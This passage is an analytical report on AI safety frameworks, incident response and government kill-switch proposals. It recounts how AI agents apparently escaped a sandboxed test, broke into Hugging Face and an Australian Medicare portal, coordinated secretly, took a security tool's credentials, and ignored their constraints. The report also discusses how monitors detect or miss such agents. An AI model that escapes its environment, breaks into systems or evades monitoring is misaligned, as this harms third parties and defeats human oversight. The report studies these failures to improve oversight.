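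OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after its first warning about Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it formally classed Astra as Critical and, in the same statement, judged the safeguards good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI therefore never fully halted development of Astra, and arguably did not have to. Until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it found that it was, it had safeguards to point to. The facts are consistent with OpenAI acting early, as a careful company should. They also fit a more suspicious reading, because OpenAI controls the date of the finding and can avoid a full halt by waiting until the safeguards are ready.

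The company had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its staff were writing the new safeguards when the company already had the dangerous model.

### Whether the new safeguards would work

The most useful of the new rules reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. In November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI announced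 a mechanism for research work that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The times add up as follows:

30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to verify and decide + 35 seconds to stop ≈ 1 hour

An hour is very fast for a human organization. It may still be slow against a model that can attack computers without supervision, and the hour starts only when the monitoring system detects a problem. But the company has removed the worst delay, a long verification during which the model keeps running.

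The evidence about Astra is encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI built traps that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56 percent of the tests when it had no production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognized the traps would produce the same result. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer of Astra's protection.

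OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The company acknowledged that this would hinder some people who wanted to find and repair flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI itself decided that all these measures were enough. In November, more than two months after judging Astra safe enough to release, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

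### Google DeepMind's looser wording

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels, but no equivalent promise to stop. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that if the available safeguards were not sufficient for a model, its response might include pausing release or further development. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later, after much more debate.

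The wording is honest in that it claims little. But Google DeepMind promises only that something might happen, so no event could show that it had broken the promise.

### What the promises leave out

In 2025, MIRI complained that AI developers' safety documents hide the hard problems. That complaint now fits some of the documents better than others. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges one of those problems, stating that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's framework also covers models that hide their abilities or undermine their safeguards, but it treats them as subjects for further research, without setting thresholds like those it has for biology and cybersecurity. MIRI's complaint still applies to OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI cleared Astra for release partly based on tests.

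Employees may notice such problems before anyone else. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework. Anthropic also accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation, whereas Alyeska fired its marine superintendent within hours of his warning. But these channels are for breaches, and a company could comply fully with a flexible policy and still use a model that its staff consider unsafe.

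OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons mainly restricts release, because the danger it covers comes from customers. But a model that is hard to control is dangerous as soon as staff run it, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Only a promise about training and internal use offers much protection against such models.

### How far to believe each promise

Anthropic's policy admits its limits but lacks a clear trigger. Its promises to delay depend on how close its rivals are and how careful they are being, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Two well-informed readers could easily disagree about whether it should have stopped. Anthropic has also never publicly carried out a pause like OpenAI's. In August it maintained that, by its own assessment, its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according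 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's current policy no longer promises control over the most advanced models, so it is not a fantasy document, but it is not much of a plan for stopping either. Outsiders can reasonably expect Anthropic to keep its existing protections and publish regular risk assessments, but they cannot count on it to pause in a close race.

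OpenAI's written framework looked worse. It set a threshold for the Critical level and required work to halt there, but specified no safeguards to put in place before work resumed. The company's actions in August are better evidence of whether it will hold back than the framework is. It stopped some valuable training, accepted the loss, and publicly described most of what it had changed. This is some evidence against the view that no company can slow down alone, though the slowdown lasted only weeks and followed an embarrassing incident.

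OpenAI's promise is therefore credible for a short, partial halt while engineers fix faults they understand. The Astra case is no evidence that the company would halt for a year if nobody knew how to make a model safe, or that it would halt because of a test result alone, without an attack on another company to prompt it.

Google DeepMind has given outsiders the least reason to expect a pause, because its 2025 wording does not identify any event that would require one. It may still be as willing to stop as the other developers.

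## Developers' incident-response plans and their record in real incidents

Once a model has broken into somebody else's computers, a promise to hold it back is no help, and the developer needs an incident-response plan. OpenAI had to respond to several incidents in 2026. Many of the dates are public, so outsiders can compare the responses with the plan, as investigators did after the oil spills.

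### OpenAI's published procedure

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still bases its decisions about dangerous capabilities on its Preparedness Framework. About two of the new document's twenty pages cover incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways the company might learn of an incident. Staff then use a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI has not published, to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell.

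Response teams next establish the cause, extent and effects of the incident, and contain it if necessary. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term repairs and "may" review what it has learned. Staff check whether any law requires a report and, if so, send one "within the required deadlines". They also consider whether to contact anyone else, which is the only step at which the victim of a break-in might hear from the company.

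An engineer could not learn from these pages whom to contact during an incident. The only responsible parties OpenAI identifies are two of its legal entities, one for compliance in California and the other for compliance in the EU. The unpublished plan may well contain names, triggers and times, and OpenAI has good reason to keep some of them private, since an attacker could use them. But it could publish the results of its drills without helping attackers.

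In the security section of its framework, OpenAI advertises "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", a harmless error like BP's reference to walruses. The framework has a more serious gap for the most capable models. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control covers models so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect when they evade human control. A response that depends on detection might never begin for such a model, and OpenAI describes no alternative.

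### What Anthropic and Z.ai have disclosed

Anthropic published its equivalent, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the framework is for meeting legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The announcement's only mention of incident response is half a sentence stating that the framework covers it.

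More is known about how Anthropic tries to detect problems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company uses AI systems to monitor its models for sabotage. These monitors can flag suspicious behavior, stall a risky action and alert staff. Anthropic has focused on testing whether they detect sabotage at all, while OpenAI has set a time limit for pausing suspicious work.

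The companies' answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute are more specific than their frameworks. OpenAI said it could quickly roll back a model worldwide, replacing it with an earlier version, or switch off functions such as tool use. It had already rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users too much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had tested a worldwide rollback within the past year and could complete one within 12 hours.

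| | Who acts | Time limits | Tested means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, May 2026 | "response teams" | "within the required deadlines" | none described for incidents |
| OpenAI's survey answer, 2025 | response leads and on-call staff | none | rollback, used on GPT-4o |
| Z.ai's survey answer, 2025 | a named incident commander and a 24-hour roster | rollback within 12 hours | rollback, restrictions on functions, one live drill |
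| Anthropic's announcement, before January 2026 | nobody named | none | none described |

The company with the best questionnaire answers has published no safety framework, and outsiders cannot check its answers as they could a drill report. OpenAI's rollback is stronger evidence because it happened in public and worked.

A rollback works well when a chatbot is behaving badly towards customers, because it removes the faulty version for everyone at once and the harm mostly stops. It helps much less when an agent inside the developer's own research network has already taken passwords from another company.

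### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the events that count as critical involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. But the law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

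According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice gives a company between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on its severity. The company must describe what happened and when, who was harmed, what part the model played, and the root cause. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within sixty days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years.

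These are firm numbers, which the companies' own documents mostly lack. But California counts from the day of discovery, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident can report it two months after it happened and still comply. The reports also go to regulators in Sacramento or Brussels, who may have no way to repair a server in Canberra that a model has broken into.

Many incidents can also fall below the legal thresholds for disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as its agents' takeover of a German wiki, though the EU's AI Act might.

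### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into it to look for the answers. OpenAI had built the test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

The agents first got round that restriction on 26 May, two days before OpenAI published its framework. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The team also saw agents leaving one another messages on a shared software service, although most were supposed to work alone. But the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant these observations were. OpenAI's framework lists employee reports as a way to detect incidents, and employees had seen these warning signs six weeks before the break-in.

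On 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the messages too. OpenAI then resumed the tests without having removed the threat, which it did not yet know existed. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt service coming online.

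The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, less than 13 hours after first running their own code there, they had high-level control across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

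OpenAI's security tool finally raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained control of a research cluster and obtained the security tool's credentials. If an intruder used such credentials to stop the tool from detecting activity, the next alert could come much later or not at all.

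On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its agents might be the intruders and contacted Hugging Face again, this time with evidence. It announced its part in the incident the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI thought it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. The six-day delay was long, given that a developer's own computers should be the easiest place to search.

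The response time from the first entry into Hugging Face can be split up as follows:

199 hours to detect + 5.5 hours to verify, decide and begin to act ≈ 205 hours

Detection took 97 percent of the incident's 205 hours. OpenAI's new rules for pausing work after a serious alert would have cut the remaining time to about an hour, saving roughly 4.5 hours. Anthropic's emphasis on whether monitors notice sabotage therefore seems well placed, at least for incidents like this one.

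OpenAI has also tried to fix detection. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to stop them. However, the company had by then used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on an incident that nobody has studied yet.

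OpenAI had also left out the safeguards provided by ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, to measure what the models could do at full strength. In a test that OpenAI wrote after the incident, models running with these safeguards were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. The closest comparison in the oil-spill cases is Alyeska's barge, which existed but was empty on the night of the accident.

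### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was smaller, and OpenAI handled it more slowly. Around dawn on 19 June, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

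OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody noticed the email until a "daily sweep" of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

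| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | from 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | by 12 August |
| Containment | by 16 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | repairs under way on 14 September |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Victim already knew | yes | no |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI took 83 days, up to 54 before it had documented the breach and at least 29 after. The delay before documentation is easier to excuse, because finding one bad run among billions is hard. But by August, the company knew what its agent had done and where. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had written that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

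OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The delay was still risky. Staff could confirm the flaw in September, so others could presumably have exploited it all summer. Even with the agent contained, Medicare's website remained at risk until its owners could fix the flaw.

The Australian government also lost time, and an AI company cannot control when a public agency reads its email. But OpenAI sent a message about a break-in to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The company could have discovered this weakness beforehand by asking a few large governments which number to call, then testing it.

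### Cases that came out late

Outside researchers documented another incident before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not gone public because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", and that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents.

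According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadline. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

Nine days later, OpenAI introduced a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and released its first six reports. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, described two of them. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In the other, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to get a citation. An analyst told Chan that the system was a step in the right direction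 but remained "internal and voluntary".

Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A severity rating normally helps responders decide how fast to move, but one assigned months later can only help people study the incident and write future plans.

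Other developers have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, according to Chan. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also acknowledged that its models broke into real systems during testing. Ranking the companies by the number of incidents they admit would be unfair, because the company that looks hardest will probably find the most.

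### Rehearsals for the day after

The executives who have been planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe are focusing on educating members of Congress quickly, according to Curi. They know regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a first disaster. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

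An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Preparing for Congress is symbolic planning almost by definition, because it aims to affect what an audience believes. It isn't sinister in itself. Hospitals also decide in advance who will talk to reporters, and politicians writing a law in a hurry will need somebody to explain the technology. Curi's report doesn't establish that the companies neglect technical drills, since one team can prepare a briefing for senators while another practises shutting down servers.

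OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Teams that "discuss and work through" a scenario are holding a workshop, as officials in Baton Rouge did when they planned for Hurricane Pam. A workshop on the Medicare case might have revealed that nobody knew whom to contact in Canberra, but somebody would have had to send an email to learn that the agency could take a day and a half to open it. People who expect a large cyberattack within a year have good reason to run live tests of this kind now and publish what goes wrong.

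### Whether the plans failed or the companies are learning

There is a strong case that the plans failed in the early stages of a response. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the agents at Hugging Face, on the Australian website or on the German wiki. Hugging Face caught the agents itself, outside researchers exposed the activity on the wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched old records.

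The incidents also revealed gaps in the plan itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its response included escalation thresholds, but after July it was developing thresholds for misaligned behaviour, such as agents secretly coordinating or bypassing security controls. It also had to specify which teams must join the response, and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. A plan without these lacks a clear trigger and a person with the authority to act, at least for incidents that set AI apart from ordinary computing.

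Even so, OpenAI's plan was not a fantasy document, because the company could have done much better with what it already had. It had monitors it could have switched on, it controlled the computers on which the models ran, and it could have written to the Australian government a month earlier. Alyeska, by contrast, could not have recovered half of a huge spill even if everyone had done their jobs. OpenAI's failure was closer to the paper safety of the Nimrod aircraft, where competent people could have found the faults but didn't do the work.

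The other reading is that these incidents are giving developers the experience that Clarke's planners never had, since nobody could practise delivering mail after a nuclear war. OpenAI's responders have traced a real intrusion by AI agents, and the company has published a timeline of it, in places to the minute. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI also paused some training and changed its monitoring and its rules for stopping and restarting work. The rule about restarts directly addresses the error of early July.

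The year before, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs and information about the tools an agent uses, and give them to investigators on request. The timeline shows how much such records can reveal, but it is an exception. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 24 cases from public sources, 21 from reports Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for most of the cases because it publishes the most, not because its models behave worst. METR also found many published accounts hard to interpret because they contain too little information.

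Organisations don't necessarily learn from incidents. On 5 July, OpenAI treated an important warning as a software fault, fixed part of it and carried on, much as PG&E had repaired small failures in its gas pipes and forgotten them. Two weeks later, OpenAI took a new warning much more seriously, but by then its agents had broken into another company. Its response may have changed because of the embarrassment rather than the plan.

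The lessons from these incidents are also limited. The research model ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could switch it off without anyone's permission, and governments did not have to shut anything down. The agents were mostly trying to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face wanted to cooperate and had already started its own investigation. Stopping a model that had copied itself to computers abroad, or one that an attacker was using against a power grid, would require help from people who might be slow or unwilling to give it.

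One event in the July incident resembled the harder case. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found tools that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies assumes that a model would hide them on purpose, but this required no planning. Responders who practise finding such leftovers on their own network will be better prepared for a wider search, though they will still need permission to search other people's machines.

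On this evidence, OpenAI's plan was inadequate for its own agents in the summer of 2026, and the company has since repaired some of the faults it could find in hindsight. Only future incidents will show whether the repairs work. Especially informative measures would be the time from a break-in to the first alert, which was eight days at Hugging Face, and the time from discovery to telling the victim, which was at least 29 days in Australia. The first may be hard to shorten as models become better at hiding, but OpenAI could shorten the second by calling victims as soon as it discovers a break-in.

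## Governments' plans for an AI catastrophe

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its computers. If they had been running on someone else's, a government could have ordered the owner to act or asked another government for help. Some governments already have emergency documents that mention AI, which they could use if an emergency came tomorrow. American politicians have also proposed new powers to shut models down, but these are not yet available.

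### What is in force

China's central government included AI security incidents in its revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which covers emergencies of every kind, from floods to epidemics. Officials grade each emergency by severity, and higher levels of government handle the more serious ones. AI incidents therefore fall under a chain of command that already deals with earthquakes, which should reduce disputes over who is responsible. But including AI incidents in the plan doesn't give officials the means to stop a model, and their experience with earthquakes won't help them decide which computers to disconnect.

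Britain's National Risk Register ranks dangers but does not assign tasks. For a sudden event, such as a flood, officials describe a reasonable worst case, then score its likelihood and the harm it would do. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that gradually weakens a country, and did not score chronic risks this way. A planner could look up the worst case for a cyberattack on the electricity supply, but not for a loss of control over an AI system. British planners had already prepared for the wrong pandemic because they concentrated on one scenario, and having no scenario for loss of control gives them even less to work from.

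In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models but did not publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). That month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had called the strategy "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is sensible, since a published list of weak points would help an attacker. However, outsiders cannot check a secret plan, and a cloud company or hospital may not know it has a part in one.

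The federal government has already taken two models offline, though almost by accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic brought the models back.

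This is the closest thing to a live test of a government-ordered shutdown of AI models, and it worked. But the government was dealing with a single American company, which ran the models itself and obeyed the order. The shutdown also went much further than officials had ordered, which could have been serious if a hospital had depended on either model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI kill switch bill on 23 July 2026 to give the government a purpose-built power. In the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law". Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill between the November elections and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch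 Bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure, such as suspending particular accounts. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

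The bill has a real trigger, unlike many of the documents that companies have published. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, and there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
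- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Ten deaths and $100 million in damage are clear thresholds, but much of the harm will have happened by the time anyone can confirm that either has been met. The loss-of-control trigger can apply earlier because it doesn't require any harm. It is also extremely broad, since an agent that pursues an unintended goal during a trivial task might qualify. To address this, the bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate, which leaves most of the judgement to the Secretary.

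Incidents also have to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" to count. Lieu's office gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of the problems the bill would solve, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. The government could argue that the attack wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could answer that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A court might well side with the government, but responders should not need a court ruling to know whether the trigger has occurred.

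A company would have to maintain the ability to stop its model, cut off users and shut the system down. The bill doesn't require a drill to show that these measures work. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit or inspection, but only after issuing an order and receiving the company's confirmation that it had complied. The bill also doesn't set a time limit in hours. The company would have to preserve its records, notify users and confirm the shutdown "as soon as practicable".

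The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is nearly fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest of them. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is about 15 percent of daily revenue, and paying it for a week might cost less than shutting down. The Attorney General could also go to court, which would probably worry such a company more.

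### California's recommendations

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, among other reasons, apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that worked together to defeat security measures. Four outside experts advised the state's Government Operations Agency, which also consulted the Office of Emergency Services.

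The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its successors.

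The announcement's list of proposals gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official or defining an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the power covers systems that officials "deem dangerous", which leaves the decision to their judgment and sets no specific condition for a shutdown. California may go further than the federal bill on testing, however. Somebody must check a company's protocol for it to be "verified", and the state would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. The legislature would decide whether the checker has to see a model actually shut down. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly from January.

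| | Who orders it | Trigger | Tested beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, in force | Commerce Department | officials' judgement | used once, in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Secretary of Homeland Security | a covered incident has occurred | no drill required; audit after an order |
| California's recommendations, proposed | "the state" | "an emergency" | "verified" protocols |

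A second group in Congress published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observes that this phrase and California's "emergency" both require judgement rather than measurement. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, similarly says it is unclear who would use such powers, what would happen when they did and when this would be justified. The criticism applies least to the Kill Switch Act, which identifies who would use them.

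Some judgement is useful, because nobody can list every dangerous event in advance. But an official with a vague power may wait for certainty, especially if a mistaken order would cut off millions of customers. The legislators could make such delay less likely by listing a few concrete signs that would justify a short suspension during an investigation.

### What researchers propose

Researchers have been more willing than legislators to plan for a model that its developer can no longer stop. RAND published several studies on the subject in 2025, stressing organizations' readiness and coordination with one another. In one, it called planning urgent and focused on the institutions governments would need first.

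RAND found no clear threshold for an emergency, and setting one is hard while people disagree about what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of the term and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether people have a clear way to regain control. The researchers warn that vague definitions could lead officials to raise false alarms over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones.

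Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into degrees by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. To separate the first two, they used the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, but its scales are arbitrary and they say the boundaries are not exact.

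Compared with these degrees, the trigger in the Kill Switch Act is broad. Under the bill, an official could declare a loss-of-control scenario over an event that Apollo Research would call a Deviation, while under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, the official would have to wait until regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. A government should probably have a low threshold for asking questions and a higher one for ordering a shutdown, but it needs a separate term for each.

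Most of Apollo Research's practical advice is about limiting what a system can do before anything goes wrong. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to book appointments. Its managers would first ask where the system will work and what else could fail if the system failed. They would then give it only the tools it needs, which would include the calendar but not the pharmacy's ordering system. Finally, they would restrict its permissions, so that it could propose changes to a surgeon's schedule but not make them. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to know what the model is capable of or inclined to do.

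Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will be enough, because businesses and militaries have strong reasons to give AI systems more access. They think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point, so they also call for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans." However, plans that affect many organizations are seldom easy to enact.

Gruetzemacher starts where prevention has failed. For events in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, his framework matches the response to three classes of severity:

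| Class | If an AI system is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human approval at set points |
| 1 | dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response | emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing |
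| 2 | shutting down power and production | shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

The American proposals cover little of what is in the table. Ordering a developer to shut down its own service would deal with much of Class 0 and some accidental events in Class 1. Neither the federal bill nor California's list of proposals includes a power to divide a network or cut off electricity.

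Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that a response should still work when both are poor and that truly catastrophic events may be easier to notice. That may be right for Class 2, but someone has to choose the class, and early on a Class 0 event could look the same as the start of a Class 2 event. In the Hugging Face incident, detection took up nearly all the time.

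### Shutting down the internet or the power

The most drastic ideas would affect the whole world. According to Gruetzemacher, one of the RAND studies analysed three of them: specialized AI tools, a shutdown of the internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The last would involve exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground to disable electronics over a huge area.

The internet consists of many thousands of networks that agree to carry one another's traffic, so shutting it down would require most of their owners to act, in countries that may not agree there is an emergency. This would be difficult even within the United States. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that cutting off a single data centre could require contacting many private firms, and that missing even one connection would be a problem. They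 describe the legal powers to force these firms to act as ill-suited, untested, or both.

The harm to bystanders would be enormous. A loss of power would endanger people on life support, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a catastrophe in supply chains. A worldwide internet shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to coordinate the response. An electromagnetic pulse would be worse because it could damage the equipment needed for recovery, and a government that saw the nuclear explosion overhead might mistake it for an attack.

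Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to even one building today. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If the owners refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, with cutting grid power a weak fallback at best.

If an AI system obviously threatened civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues were more concerned with a moderately dangerous system that its developer cannot shut down, running on computers that people can locate. Officials would have good reason to stop such a system but not enough to break the law, so plans for the end of the world don't help much in this case.

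### A model on rented computers abroad

Suppose that a model from an American company has copied itself to rented computers in the United States and three other countries. It is doing harm, but people could still stop it. This case is harder than anything OpenAI faced in 2026, but it is a reasonable test of government plans because it would require much less than a worldwide shutdown.

It isn't clear who would detect an escaped copy of a model. The developer monitors its own computers, so it may see the copy leave but not what the copy does next. The company renting out the computers the copy runs on would see only a customer. The first to notice might be the victim of a break-in, as at Hugging Face, who would then have to work out that the intruder was an AI model and whose it was. The developer is probably best placed to confirm this. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to report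 to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of the incident, but it would not require any report from a foreign cloud company with no model of its own.

Authority is a bigger problem. The Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down, and the developer could obey within minutes without affecting a single copy. The bill covers companies that run a powerful AI system and sell access to it. A company that merely rents out computers doesn't clearly fit that description, though the Secretary could revise the definitions every year. Colgan and colleagues set out the possible steps as a ladder, which can be adapted to this case:

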